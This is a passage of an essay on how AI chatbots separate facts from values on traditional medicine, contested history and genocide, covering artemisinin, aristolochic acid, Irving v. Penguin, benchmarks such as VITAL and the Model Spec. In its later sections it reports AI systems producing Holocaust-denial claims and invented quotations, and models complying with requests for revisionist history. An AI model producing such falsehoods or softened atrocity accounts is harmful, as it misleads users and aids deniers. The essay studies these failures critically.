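| Is it safe, alone and with other drugs? | Toxicology, patient records and reports of side effects | Pharmacists and toxicologists, with users reporting what they take together |
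| What does it mean to the people who use it? | Those people's own accounts | Users, including some who gave it up |
| What should this person do? | The answers above, and the person's own priorities | The user, with clinicians explaining the risks |

The claim-by-claim procedure for mixed questions would lead to much the same division, but it doesn't settle how much weight long use should have in the first two rows. That depends on which effects people can notice without trials or medical records, and two Chinese herbs provide contrasting evidence.

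### A recipe that led to a malaria drug

In 1967 the Chinese government set up a secret programme to find a malaria drug for soldiers fighting for North Vietnam. The chemist Youyou Tu led one of the research groups. Liao (2009), in *Discovery of Artemisinin (Qinghaosu)*, describes how her group picked out 640 of more than 2,000 herbal preparations that might act against malaria. They then tested over 380 extracts, from about 200 herbs, on infected rodents. An extract of qinghao, or sweet wormwood, looked promising, but the researchers could not repeat the result.

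Tu found a clue in a handbook of emergency prescriptions that the physician Ge Hong wrote in about 340 AD. In the translation in *Innovating Chinese Herbal Medicine*, Ge Hong told readers to soak a handful of qinghao in two litres of water, wring out the juice and drink it all. Herbalists usually boil their herbs, so Tu suspected that heat had been destroying the active ingredient. Her group tried extracting it at a low temperature, and the extract worked. In 1972 they obtained crystals of the substance now called artemisinin. In clinical trials it was highly effective, even against parasites resistant to the older drug chloroquine. According to *Natural Products That Changed Society*, chemists also turned it into a derivative that worked better. Tu shared the 2015 Nobel Prize in medicine.

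The chemists needed a detail from Ge Hong's recipe, but they could not have relied on the old texts alone. Herbalists had also recommended qinghao for haemorrhoids, lice, boils and convulsions, as *Artemisinin Antimalarials* reports, and an earlier physician had treated fevers with a boiled mixture containing the herb. *The Biosynthesis of Artemisinin (Qinghaosu) and the Phytochemistry of Artemisia annua* dates the first text that may specifically identify it as a malaria remedy to 1596, and notes that the ancient writers may sometimes have meant a different species. Tu's group started with 640 recipes, and only one herb among them yielded a major new drug. The others were not necessarily useless, but a patient could not have known from tradition alone which one to take.

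### A herb whose harm went unnoticed

In the early 1990s, doctors in Belgium saw a group of women whose kidneys were failing unusually fast. All had taken slimming pills containing Chinese herbs. *Systematic Overview of Aristolochic Acids* explains that the pills should have contained the plant *Stephania tetrandra*, but someone had mistakenly substituted *Aristolochia fangchi*, which contains aristolochic acid. Doctors identified about 100 cases in Belgium, and *Contribution of biotransformation enzymes to the development of renal injury* reports that half of these patients needed dialysis or a transplant. When surgeons later removed and examined the kidneys of some of the women, 95% had cancer or abnormal cells that can lead to it.

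Herbalists in Taiwan prescribed aristolochic acid on purpose, so its harms there can't be put down to a mix-up like the one in the slimming pills. According to *Latency period of aristolochic acid-induced upper urinary tract urothelial carcinoma*, at least 39% of Taiwan's people took products containing it between 1997 and 2003. Those who took more had higher risks of kidney failure and urinary tract cancer, and many tumours carried a pattern of mutations typical of the substance. Taiwan banned most of these products in 2003, and *Reduction in the Incidence of Urological Cancers* found that some of these cancers became less common afterwards. Other changes could have contributed to the fall, but the mutations are hard to explain without aristolochic acid.

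People had used *Aristolochia* as a medicine for centuries without discovering this, because the cancers involved are so rare that even an observant healer could not notice an increase. In 2012, cancers of the renal pelvis and ureter, the parts of the urinary tract nearest the kidneys, affected 4.77 of every 100,000 people in Taiwan. At that rate, a healer with 1,000 patients would see one case about every 21 years. If a herb doubled the risk, the healer would see one about every ten years, often long after the patient had stopped taking it.

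### What long use can reveal

Long use of a remedy is fairly good evidence about effects that are quick, common and hard to explain otherwise. If a plant makes most people vomit within an hour, its users will know, and they will also know which part to use and when to pick it. They are much less likely to detect rare harm or harm that takes years to appear. They can also be wrong about benefits when an illness usually clears up by itself, as coughs do. A remedy's appearance in many old books adds less support than it seems to, because herbalists, like the experts Goldman would discount, often copied from one another.

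Traditional use of a remedy can't show whether it is safe to take with drugs that earlier generations did not have. Europeans have long used St John's wort for low mood, but it speeds up the breakdown of ciclosporin, a drug that stops the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. Some transplant patients who took both began to reject their new organs.

Modern doctors can miss slow harm too. Researchers in Taiwan could link the herbs to cancer because a national insurance database recorded what millions of people had taken. The advantage came from keeping records and comparing groups, which researchers can do for any tradition's remedies.

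### The WHO strategy and its critics

In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the *Global traditional medicine strategy 2025-2034*. Its four objectives are to strengthen the evidence, regulate products and practitioners, bring safe and effective treatments into health systems, and make wider use of traditional knowledge in other policies. Its nine guiding principles include both evidence and Indigenous peoples' rights. WHO's *Draft global traditional medicine strategy (2025–2034)* (2024) proposed equally strict standards for all products used as medicines and proposed that healers help design the research.

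Governments disagreed about how to combine these aims. In *WHO adopts new global strategy on traditional medicine*, Davison (2025) quotes a WHO director who said that some countries wanted exactly the same rules for traditional and other medicines, while others wanted "almost exactly opposite".

The European Union refused to support the draft in February 2025. In its statement, *WHO 156th Executive Board* (2025), the EU distinguished between safeguarding traditional knowledge and integrating it into medical systems, and warned that a vague umbrella term could promote ineffective or harmful practices. A chatbot can respect the same distinction by describing any tradition in as much detail as a user wants while recommending only treatments that the evidence supports.

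The People's Health Movement (PHM), an activist network, raised the opposite objection. It argued that the strategy favours Western science over Indigenous ways of knowing, and that demanding "evidence-based" validation could displace practices rooted in land, culture and spirituality (PHM, 2025). This is a good reason not to demand a clinical trial of a ceremony, but not to exempt a herb from a safety test, since kidney damage would harm people who value the herb as much as anyone else. PHM also wants communities to control research on their knowledge and share in the profits, which would be compatible with strict tests.

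In *Policy implications of WHO's Global traditional medicine strategy 2025–2034*, WHO staff also describe a practical obstacle, a lack of suitable research methods, that holds back the evidence (Wong, Ahn and colleagues, 2025). Suitable methods need not be less strict. Chinese herbalists, for example, often prescribe a different mixture for each patient, which seems to rule out an ordinary drug trial. In 1998 Alan Bensoussan and colleagues solved this problem by randomly assigning 116 people with irritable bowel syndrome to an individual mixture, a standard mixture or a placebo. Both herbal treatments did better than the placebo, but only the patients with individual mixtures were still better 14 weeks after treatment ended.

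A developer should not treat WHO's general support for traditional medicine as evidence that a particular remedy works. The journalist Disha Shetty reports in *WHO's Big Push to Integrate Traditional Medicine into Global Healthcare Framework* (2025) that India's government, which promotes its own medical traditions, gave WHO $85 million over ten years for work on traditional medicine. In *The WHO endorses quackery…even homeopathy!* (2023), the sceptical blog Respectful Insolence called an earlier WHO summit in India one-sided propaganda. The funding is a reason to look for the trials behind a claim, though it does not prove bias.

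Even the figures on traditional medicine's popularity need checking. Davison writes that more than 80% of the world's population relies on it. According to a WHO release, reposted by Africa Global Village as *WHO hosts the second Global Summit to advance evidence, integration and innovation*, 170 of 194 member states (88% of countries, not of people) report that 40–90% of their people use it.

### Respect without relativism

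The philosopher Fulvio Mazzocchi (2022), in *Valuing Epistemic Heritage without Embracing Relativism*, defends traditional knowledge but refuses to assume, without examining them, that all systems of knowledge are equally valid. He thinks every perspective reveals some parts of reality and hides others, so losing a tradition can mean losing knowledge, for example about how to live sustainably. But he also discusses Paul Feyerabend's idea that some approaches fail because reality resists them.

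Mazzocchi is unsure whether this resistance is the same for everyone or whether each community's world resists in its own way. The effects of aristolochic acid suggest that at least some of it is the same. Belgian dieters and Taiwanese patients took the acid with very different beliefs about medicine. In parts of the Balkans, villagers ate it unknowingly because seeds of a plant that contains it had got into their flour. People in all three places developed kidney disease and the same kind of cancer.

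He also takes seriously the stronger view that outsiders should accept another community's own tests of what counts as a fact. That is reasonable for questions about what a plant means in a ritual. But if a chatbot applied it to questions about kidney damage, its safety warnings would depend on what the user already believed.

In 1998 Marcia Angell and Jerome Kassirer, then editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued that medicine should be classified only by whether researchers have adequately tested it, which leaves no need for a separate category of traditional medicine. Artemisinin fits this view well, since doctors prescribe it because of the trials rather than Ge Hong's writings.

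Angell and Kassirer are right about whether a remedy works and whether it is safe. Their rule does not settle what a remedy means to its users or who should profit from it. It can also mislead people who take "untested" to mean "useless". WHO estimates that traditional medicine receives less than 1% of the world's health research funding, so many remedies have never been properly tested. Homeopathy, by contrast, has been tested often, and researchers have found no reliable benefit beyond placebo. A chatbot should tell users whether a remedy is untested or has been tested and found not to work.

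### Beliefs that change the advice

Some beliefs affect what a person should do without affecting any medical fact. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman calls a patient's account of an illness an explanatory model. In 1978 he, Leon Eisenberg and Byron Good suggested that doctors ask patients what they think caused the problem, why it started when it did, what treatment they expect and what they fear most. A doctor who disagrees with the answers can still use them to explain the medical view clearly and negotiate a treatment that the patient will follow.

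Fasting during Ramadan is a good example. Some diabetes drugs, including insulin, can lower blood sugar dangerously when a person does not eat. Simply telling people with diabetes not to fast would be safe if they obeyed, but many do not. In a 2001 survey of 12,243 people with diabetes in 13 countries, 79% of Muslims with type 2 diabetes said they had fasted for at least 15 days of Ramadan. A chatbot should therefore explain who is at high risk and should not fast. It should tell others to see a doctor weeks beforehand about changing their doses, to test their blood sugar, and to break the fast if it falls too low.

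Muslim annotators could improve an answer about fasting with diabetes in ways that an endocrinologist might not. Some patients avoid testing their blood sugar because they think a finger prick breaks the fast, and annotators could add that many religious scholars say it does not. They could also point out that Islam exempts people from fasting if it would harm their health. Both points concern religious teaching, but they could prevent a medical emergency.

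Many Chinese families expect a new mother to "sit the month", which means resting indoors, eating warm food and avoiding cold. Most of this is harmless, and the help from relatives may be very welcome. But the risk of blood clots is high in the weeks after birth, and staying in bed adds to it. Women have also suffered heatstroke during the month. A chatbot can support the rest and the warm food while encouraging her to walk around the home and keep the room cool in summer. In some places, families put dung on a newborn's umbilical stump, which can cause fatal tetanus. A chatbot should not compromise on this and should tell them plainly not to do it.

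Annotators can help developers write such answers, but a model should not guess a user's beliefs from their language or nationality. Kleinman and Peter Benson warned in 2006 against reducing a culture to a list of traits. Many people who write in Arabic do not fast, and a model can ask in one sentence whether a user does.

### What VITAL measures

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether language models reflect differing views about health. It contains 13,601 short descriptions of situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions on topics such as vaccination, abortion and homeopathy, all taken from existing datasets about morals and public opinion. A language model selected the items. People checked a tenth of them and judged 80% of that sample to be about health.

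The benchmark tests three kinds of pluralism. The "Overton" part tests whether an answer covers all the reasonable values that bear on a situation. The "steerable" part tests whether the model answers according to a particular value or group. The "distributional" part tests whether the model's probabilities for the possible answers match the split of opinion, for example in a country's polls.

Shetty and colleagues tested eight models, most of them small and all now old. Gemma-7B had the best Overton score, 40.6%, with an added instruction to reflect diverse values. This simple instruction usually worked better than a more elaborate method in which the main model summarises comments from several models trained on different political viewpoints.

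Much of this difference may come from answer length. The scoring program checks an answer sentence by sentence, so a longer answer has more chances to match a value. With the simple instruction, ChatGPT covered 32.2% of the values in an average of 11.6 sentences, or about 2.8 percentage points per sentence. With the elaborate method, it covered 18.1% in an average of 5.2 sentences, or about 3.5 percentage points per sentence.

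Leaving accuracy out of the score is a more serious problem. One of the situations is "donating a kidney when i have only one". Shetty and colleagues criticise one answer for omitting autonomy and religious beliefs, although this person most needs to know that donating their only kidney would leave them dependent on dialysis or a transplant. The distributional part would cause a similar problem if developers applied it to facts. If half the people in a country believed that homeopathy cures infections, a model that gave this claim a 50% chance of being true would get a perfect score.

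Two later papers use the same measures, including scoring Overton answers by the values they cover. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) uses VITAL to test a method in which models take on different roles, and *VISPA* (2026) uses it to test automatic selection of relevant values. For *VISPA*, two people and GPT-4 also chose the more pluralistic of two answers. These tests are sensible for end-of-life care, where people who agree on the medical facts want different things. For a herbal remedy, developers would need to add accuracy criteria, such as those physicians wrote for HealthBench.

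VITAL is also entirely in English, so it cannot show whether a user who asks about a remedy in Hindi gets the same safety warning as one who asks in English. In 2024, Yiqiao Jin and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 answered health questions less accurately and less consistently in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi than in English. Newer models may have narrowed this gap. A developer could check by asking the same question in several languages and scoring accuracy and respect separately.

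The choice of reference material also matters. In December 2025, WHO launched an online library with more than 1.6 million records on traditional medicine. A chatbot that searches it will need to distinguish a report that people use a plant for fever from a trial in which the plant reduced fever.

### Two answers about a child's fever

Suppose a mother and her young son have just returned from a region with malaria. He has a fever, and she asks a chatbot whether her family's qinghao tea will cure him.

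One model replies that her family is carrying on a tradition more than 2,000 years old, and that the Nobel Prize confirmed its wisdom. It suggests giving him the tea twice a day and seeing a doctor if he is no better after a week. The reply is warm and its history is roughly right, but he could die if she follows the advice, because malaria can kill a child within a day or two of the first symptoms.

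Another model replies that her family's herb contains the substance from which chemists developed some of the best malaria drugs. It explains that the amount in a tea varies and may be too small to cure him. It tells her to take him for a blood test immediately, and to let the doctor know where they have travelled and whether he has drunk any of the tea.

The second answer is still right even though some home preparations are stronger than others. *Ancient Chinese Methods Are Remarkably Effective for the Preparation of Artemisinin-Rich Extracts* reports that old techniques can produce extracts with potent activity against malaria. But a mother cannot measure the dose in her kitchen, and WHO advises against using the plant itself to treat malaria.

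Raters asked only about respect might score the two answers equally, as might a program that counts values. A developer therefore needs doctors to reject the first answer before anyone compares tone. People who use the tea could then improve the second answer. They might point out that some families call a different plant qinghao, or that a mother who expects a doctor to laugh at her will probably not mention the tea unless the chatbot explains why it matters.

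## Historical questions

Historians cannot test a claim about the past in a new trial, as researchers can with a herbal remedy. They depend on what people wrote down, remembered or left in the ground, and powerful groups have usually left more records than others. Outsiders therefore have a good chance of knowing something that specialists have missed. Governments and extremists can exploit that possibility by presenting a fabricated account as a neglected point of view.

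### What happened, why, and how to describe it

A historical answer can cover what happened, why it happened, and how to describe and judge it. People usually agree most on the first and least on the last, as with the atomic bombing of Hiroshima.

Historians agree that an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and that most of the dead were civilians. Researchers are all trying to estimate the same number, deaths by the end of that year, but their figures range from about 70,000 to 140,000, partly because nobody knows how many people were in the city.

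Historians agree much less about why Japan surrendered nine days later. Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give most weight to the bomb, while Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argued in *Racing the Enemy* (2005) that the Soviet Union's entry into the war mattered more. Both sides can cite Emperor Hirohito. In his broadcast of 15 August he mentioned a cruel new bomb, but in his message to the armed forces two days later he mentioned the Soviet Union and not the bomb. The dispute is about facts, even though the evidence may never settle it.

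People disagree most about whether the atomic bombing of Japan was right. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of Americans called it justified, compared with 14% of Japanese. Some of that gap may come from different beliefs about why Japan surrendered. But two people who think the bomb shortened the war can still disagree about whether that justified killing tens of thousands of civilians.

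Values also affect which facts an answer includes. One model might write that Hiroshima contained a major army headquarters and that Japan surrendered nine days after the bombing. Another might write that the bomb killed thousands of schoolchildren who were clearing firebreaks. Every sentence in both answers is true, but the answers leave very different impressions. In 1995 the Smithsonian Institution cancelled a planned exhibition around the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the bomb, after veterans' groups complained that it dwelt on Japanese suffering. The museum then displayed part of the aircraft with little commentary, which also involved choosing what to leave out.

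The names of historical events raise the same problem, because many of them, such as "massacre" and "liberation", both describe and judge what happened. People whose families lived through an event can often tell when an answer has omitted or softened something important, and they sometimes know facts about it that specialists do not.

### Testimony that specialists rejected

Sir John Franklin and 128 other men sailed into the Canadian Arctic in 1845 on HMS *Erebus* and HMS *Terror*, and none returned. In 1854 the explorer John Rae reported that Inuit had told him the men had starved and some had eaten their dead. Charles Dickens replied in his magazine that nobody should trust such a story from the Inuit, who might have killed the sailors.

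The bones supported the Inuit account. In 1997 Anne Keenleyside and colleagues reported cut marks on 92 bones from one site, in a pattern that suggested people had removed the flesh. In 2024 researchers used DNA to identify a jawbone with cut marks as that of James Fitzjames, the captain of *Erebus*.

Inuit had also told nineteenth-century searchers that one ship had ended up far to the south, and that Inuit had boarded it there. Canadian archaeologists found *Erebus* in that area in 2014. Two years later another team found *Terror* after Sammy Kogvik, an Inuk hunter, told them he had once seen a mast sticking out of the ice in a nearby bay. These discoveries did not confirm every story, and some recorded accounts conflict. Researchers still do not know why the crews abandoned the ships, or whether some of the men later returned and sailed *Erebus* south.

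Historians made a similar mistake about Sally Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved at Monticello, his plantation in Virginia. Her son Madison told an Ohio newspaper in 1873 that Jefferson was the father of him and his siblings. Jefferson's white grandchildren said the father was one of Jefferson's nephews, and for more than a century most biographers believed them. In 1997 Annette Gordon-Reed, a legal scholar and historian, showed that the biographers had looked hard for weaknesses in Madison's account while overlooking similar ones in the grandchildren's.

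The next year Eugene Foster and colleagues compared Y chromosomes, which pass almost unchanged from father to son. A male-line descendant of Hemings's youngest son, Eston, matched Jefferson's male-line relatives but not the nephews'. The test could not show that Thomas Jefferson was the father, because his brother Randolph and other relatives would have had the same Y chromosome. But Jefferson's records show that he was at Monticello around the time Hemings conceived each of the children she had there. The foundation that runs Monticello concluded in 2000 that Jefferson was very probably Eston's father and most likely the father of all her recorded children. Most members of a separate commission of scholars called the claim unproven in 2001, but most historians now accept it.

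Thomas Woodson's descendants had long said that he was also a son of Jefferson and Hemings, but the same study found that their Y chromosomes did not match the Jefferson line. Both families' claims deserved testing, but always believing the excluded group would have led to the wrong answer about Woodson, just as trusting the biographers did about Madison Hemings.

The DNA evidence cannot settle what to call Jefferson's conduct. Some writers say "relationship" and others say "rape" because Jefferson owned Hemings and she was about 14 when she joined his household in Paris.

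### How a court told dissent from falsification

Holocaust deniers often present themselves as excluded critics too. The English writer David Irving sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, for calling him a denier who distorted evidence. English libel law required the defendants to prove that the description was substantially true. The judge, Gray (2000), ruled in *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited* that they had proved it.

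Gray left it to historians to decide what happened under the Nazis, and asked whether Irving had treated the available evidence as an objective historian would. He praised Irving's archival research and military history, and accepted that merely questioning aspects of the Holocaust does not make someone a denier. Historians have themselves replaced the Soviet figure of four million deaths at Auschwitz with an estimate of about 1.1 million.

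The defendants selected 19 instances where they said Irving had distorted evidence, and Gray found their criticisms almost always well-founded. In one instance, the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler had written down an instruction not to kill the Jews on a single transport from Berlin. Irving presented the note as "incontrovertible evidence" that Hitler had forbidden the killing of Jews in general.

Gray looked at such errors together to decide whether they were deliberate. Nearly all made Hitler look better, and Gray found none that made Hitler look worse. If each honest mistake were equally likely to help or harm Hitler, ten mistakes would all help him about once in 1,000 times. But an honest historian with a mistaken theory might also misread one document after another in the same direction, so Gray looked for other signs. He found that Irving applied double standards, relying on an undated,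 unsigned copy of a note that suited him while dismissing an inconvenient letter about the Auschwitz ovens as a forgery. Irving also often gave unconvincing explanations for leaving out evidence, took back some of the admissions he made at the trial, and had a political motive.

Gray accepted some of Irving's points about individual pieces of evidence for the gas chambers. Few of the building plans mention gas, for example, and some witnesses exaggerated. But documents and witnesses supported one another, and Gray saw no sign that the witnesses had copied from each other. By contrast, Irving had relied on a report by Fred Leuchter, who assumed that it takes a higher concentration of cyanide to kill people than to fumigate clothes, when it actually takes one 22 times lower.

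Gray had to examine Irving's motives because Lipstadt had accused him of deliberate falsification. Developers can usually judge an objection without knowing the motive behind it, but reviewers can still use Gray's comparisons to assess an account whose footnotes look sound. They can check whether it treats convenient and inconvenient documents alike and mentions the strongest evidence against it.

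### The name "Armenian genocide"

From 1915 the Ottoman government deported Armenians from most of Anatolia. Massacres, hunger and disease killed about 600,000 to 1.5 million of them. Turkey accepts that many Armenians died, but attributes the deaths to wartime conditions and rejects the word "genocide", which more than 30 countries use. American presidents mostly avoided the word for decades to protect the alliance with Turkey, until Joe Biden used it in 2021. No new discovery about 1915 explains that change, so a government's choice of word is poor evidence of what happened.

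The word "genocide" has a definition that can be checked against evidence. The 1948 UN Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Whether Ottoman leaders had that intent is a question for historians. Most genocide scholars conclude that they did, and the International Association of Genocide Scholars affirmed this in 1997. A minority, including Guenter Lewy, accept that a huge number of people died but doubt that the government planned the deaths.

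Armenians also use the name *Medz Yeghern*, "the great crime". When President Obama used it in place of "genocide", many Armenian Americans objected that he was avoiding the word. Armenian annotators could explain why the same phrase can be mournful or evasive, which a model might not learn from a dictionary. Turkish annotators might point out that many Muslim civilians died in the same war. Those deaths belong in an account of the war, but they do not show what the government intended for the Armenians.

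In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the freedom of expression of Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, by convicting him for calling the Armenian genocide an "international lie". The court did not decide whether the killings were genocide. Perinçek's right to deny the genocide does not justify false balance in a chatbot's answer. A good answer would call the killings genocide, say that most scholars do too, and explain Turkey's objection.

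### How much history models know

Jakob Hauser and colleagues built the best-known test, HiST-LLM, in 2024 from a databank that records features of past societies. It has 36,000 data points on more than 600 societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that seven models scored between 33.6% and 46% on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. Those models are now old, and *Reasoning4Sciences* notes that researchers had not yet systematically compared reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with other models on historical tasks.

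*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) compared leading models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students, using questions based on China's imperial examinations. The models were competitive at historical reasoning, but on facts and the meaning of terms they were far behind historians who had reference books. A model that explains an event well may therefore still get its details wrong.

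Models also do worse on history from outside the English-speaking world, including French history, according to earlier research cited in *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), which tests models on Polish school-leaving exams. Specialists in those histories could help, and some would have to work from sources in languages other than English.

### Omissions and requests for false history

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested whether models repeat distorted historical accounts that governments or political movements have promoted. They collected 500 events from 45 countries and wrote a factual and a revisionist account of each. They then asked five models for 11 kinds of text about each event, including museum labels, speeches and textbook passages. Three AI judges decided whether each answer was closer to the factual or the revisionist account.

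| Model | Non-factual answers to neutral requests | Non-factual answers when asked for the revisionist version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

Given neutral requests, the models rarely endorsed the revisionist account outright. More often, they treated both accounts as equally valid, or left out or softened the worst facts. Ortu and colleagues give the example of describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". Results were among the worst for social media posts and museum labels, and among the best for fact-checks and textbook passages.

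The rates for neutral requests probably overstate the problem, because the non-factual group includes answers that the judges then rated as mostly factual. These made up 16% of the ratings in that group for GPT-4.1-mini and 25% for Qwen3-32B. No historians helped write the accounts, and all five models were medium-sized. The much higher rates in the last column measure something else, since a student who asks for a one-sided speech to practise debating is not being deceived. Someone else could use the same speech to deceive people, so how far models should comply with such requests is partly a question of value.

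The omissions are the best reason to involve people with differing connections to an event, since an automatic check of each sentence would not detect missing information. Ortu and colleagues did not test this. Their own selection of cases also shows how hard it is to be complete. They left out Turkey because other cases already covered genocide denial, so their results don't cover how models describe the Armenian genocide.

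*AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, describes how AI models can produce falsehoods when they lack information. ChatGPT invented a "Holocaust by drowning", a campaign of mass murder that never took place. Google's chatbot Bard made up quotations from witnesses. When researchers asked Bard about a 1941 massacre in the Ukrainian town of Liubar, it used details from the better-known killings at Babyn Yar and made false claims about how the victims died and whether Ukrainians took part.

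Makhortykh warns that relying only on a few trusted sources may also narrow what people learn, and reports that 60–80% of the top image results for "Holocaust" showed one site, Auschwitz-Birkenau. Local historians and victims' families could tell developers about places like Liubar, and archivists could check their accounts.

### Answers that change with the language

The language of a question can also affect the answer. In one study that Makhortykh describes, Bard declined to answer 1% of questions about the Holocaust in Ukraine when researchers asked in English, but more than 30% when they asked the same questions in Russian.

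Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, found similar differences on disputed borders. They wrote questions about 251 territories in the languages of the countries that claim them, 49 languages in all. Asked whether Ceuta, a Spanish city on the coast of North Africa, belongs to Spain or Morocco, a model chose Spain in Spanish and English but Morocco in Arabic. Li and colleagues measured this bias by how often a model names the country in control:

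bias = (rate in that country's language − rate in the other claimants' languages) / rate in the other claimants' languages.

If a model names the controlling country 80% of the time in that country's language and 50% of the time in the other languages, its bias is (80 − 50) / 50, or 60%.

Part of the problem is that the question conflates who governs Ceuta with who should govern it. A model could give the same accurate answer in every language by saying that Spain governs the city and Morocco claims it.

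Many chatbots now search for sources before they answer, which can reduce or increase the differences. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) let a model search state media before answering the same border questions. Its answers diverged most when it searched only outlets from the country associated with the question's language, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian. In an earlier experiment with Wikipedia, the model's answers were most consistent when it searched in several languages. This is some evidence for using diverse sources on factual questions, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

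*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 15 of 17 models took different positions on Taiwan in Chinese and English. It counts repeating the Chinese government's position as a fault, so its scores depend partly on a view about who is right. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, measured only which way models lean. They asked models to agree or disagree with statements about US–China disputes and with reversed versions of the same statements, so a model that agreed with everything would score zero. On a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US), all 11 models leaned more towards China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. The average shift in Portuguese was only 0.12, so using a language other than English explains little of the shift in Mandarin.

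These statements mostly concern present policy, so a model's lean on them may not carry over to history. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) uses a more direct method, giving models two countries' conflicting accounts of the same event and asking them to evaluate both.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Grok posted a reply on X expressing scepticism about the figure of six million murdered Jews without primary evidence, although a vast amount of primary evidence exists. A later Grok reply attributed this to an unauthorised change to its instructions, an explanation its developer, xAI, had given for other false claims that week.

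In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus. Irving had made much the same argument, and Gray had rejected it in 2000. Among other evidence, Gray cited a 1943 letter ordering a gas-tight door with a spy-hole, which a room for fumigating objects would hardly need. Grok later corrected itself. French prosecutors added the post to an investigation of X and searched X's Paris offices in February 2026.

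In January 2026, German memorial sites asked social media companies to act against AI-generated pictures of invented Holocaust scenes, such as prisoners meeting their liberators. Many of these pictures portray the victims sympathetically, so a rater asked only whether they are respectful might approve them. But they can still help deniers. Makhortykh warns that once people know AI can produce convincing fakes, it becomes easier to dismiss real photographs and testimony as fake.

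## Where AI developers and governments draw the line

Developers want their chatbots to say yes when someone asks whether the Nazis murdered people in gas chambers at Auschwitz, but most would rather the chatbot described several views when someone asks whether euthanasia should be legal. Each company therefore needs a way to tell factual questions from questions of value, and governments have started to set their own rules.

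### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 separates factual questions, matters of taste and moral questions. Models should emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support" when asked whether the Earth is flat. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, they should usually describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But if asked whether slavery should be legal, they should clearly call it wrong. This is similar to the human rights floor that González Barman and colleagues propose.

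On topics with several perspectives, OpenAI wants its models to give each significant view attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Those two measures can conflict. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 37% of Americans said that God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years. If acceptance alone decided, that view would get 111 words of a 300-word answer on human origins, but the evidence would not justify presenting it as a serious rival to evolution. OpenAI's rule for factual questions favours going by the evidence, but a model will follow that rule only if it has recognised the question as factual.

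Under the Spec, models should also avoid false neutrality when there is no valid opposing view, and give the same facts however a user phrases a question. OpenAI also treats refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a kind of agenda. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the assumption that vaccines cause autism.

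These protections are strongest in ChatGPT itself, where OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity. Businesses that build chatbots on OpenAI's models can override the defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions can change the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, so that any shift stays transparent. But the shift may be transparent only to the business that gives the instruction. In one of the Spec's examples, a business has the model argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction.

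Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than on detailed rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should offer balanced information on political subjects and not volunteer opinions. This restraint applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some users dislike the answer. This is a better test than OpenAI's rule of proportion because a belief's popularity doesn't count, although someone has to decide who is informed.

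Employees at OpenAI write and approve the Spec, and employees at Anthropic write the constitution, so they decide in general terms what counts as contested. In a conversation, the model has to decide whether the user's question is contested under those terms. Claude also does this during training, since Anthropic uses it to write example conversations and rank possible responses according to the constitution. If Claude mistook a settled question for an open one, it could repeat the mistake across many training examples.

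OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics, but cannot settle which values to put first. That is a reasonable case for writing rules about values. It is less helpful for questions such as whether a herbal tea is safe, where even a very capable model would need both good evidence and a decision about acceptable risk. One commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post about the first version of the Model Spec, wanted models to separate empirical claims from value judgements instead of presenting "both sides". For mixed questions, that would be more useful than first labelling the whole question as one of fact or value.

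Google and xAI have published less detailed rules. Under Google's guidelines, its Gemini app should give multiple points of view by default on political and contested topics. xAI publishes its standing instructions to Grok. In July 2025, it instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that instruction the same month after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, although the company later blamed the posts on a separate code change. Requiring claims to be well substantiated was sensible, but xAI left Grok to judge which claims were.

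### What companies asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, used a website where people voted on short statements and could add their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept statements that had support across groups with different opinions and turned them into principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic was already using.

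One of the public's principles favoured responses that give balanced and objective information reflecting all sides of a situation. This would suit a question about euthanasia, but it could produce false balance in an answer about the age of the Earth. The principle therefore affects factual answers, even though nobody asked participants to decide facts.

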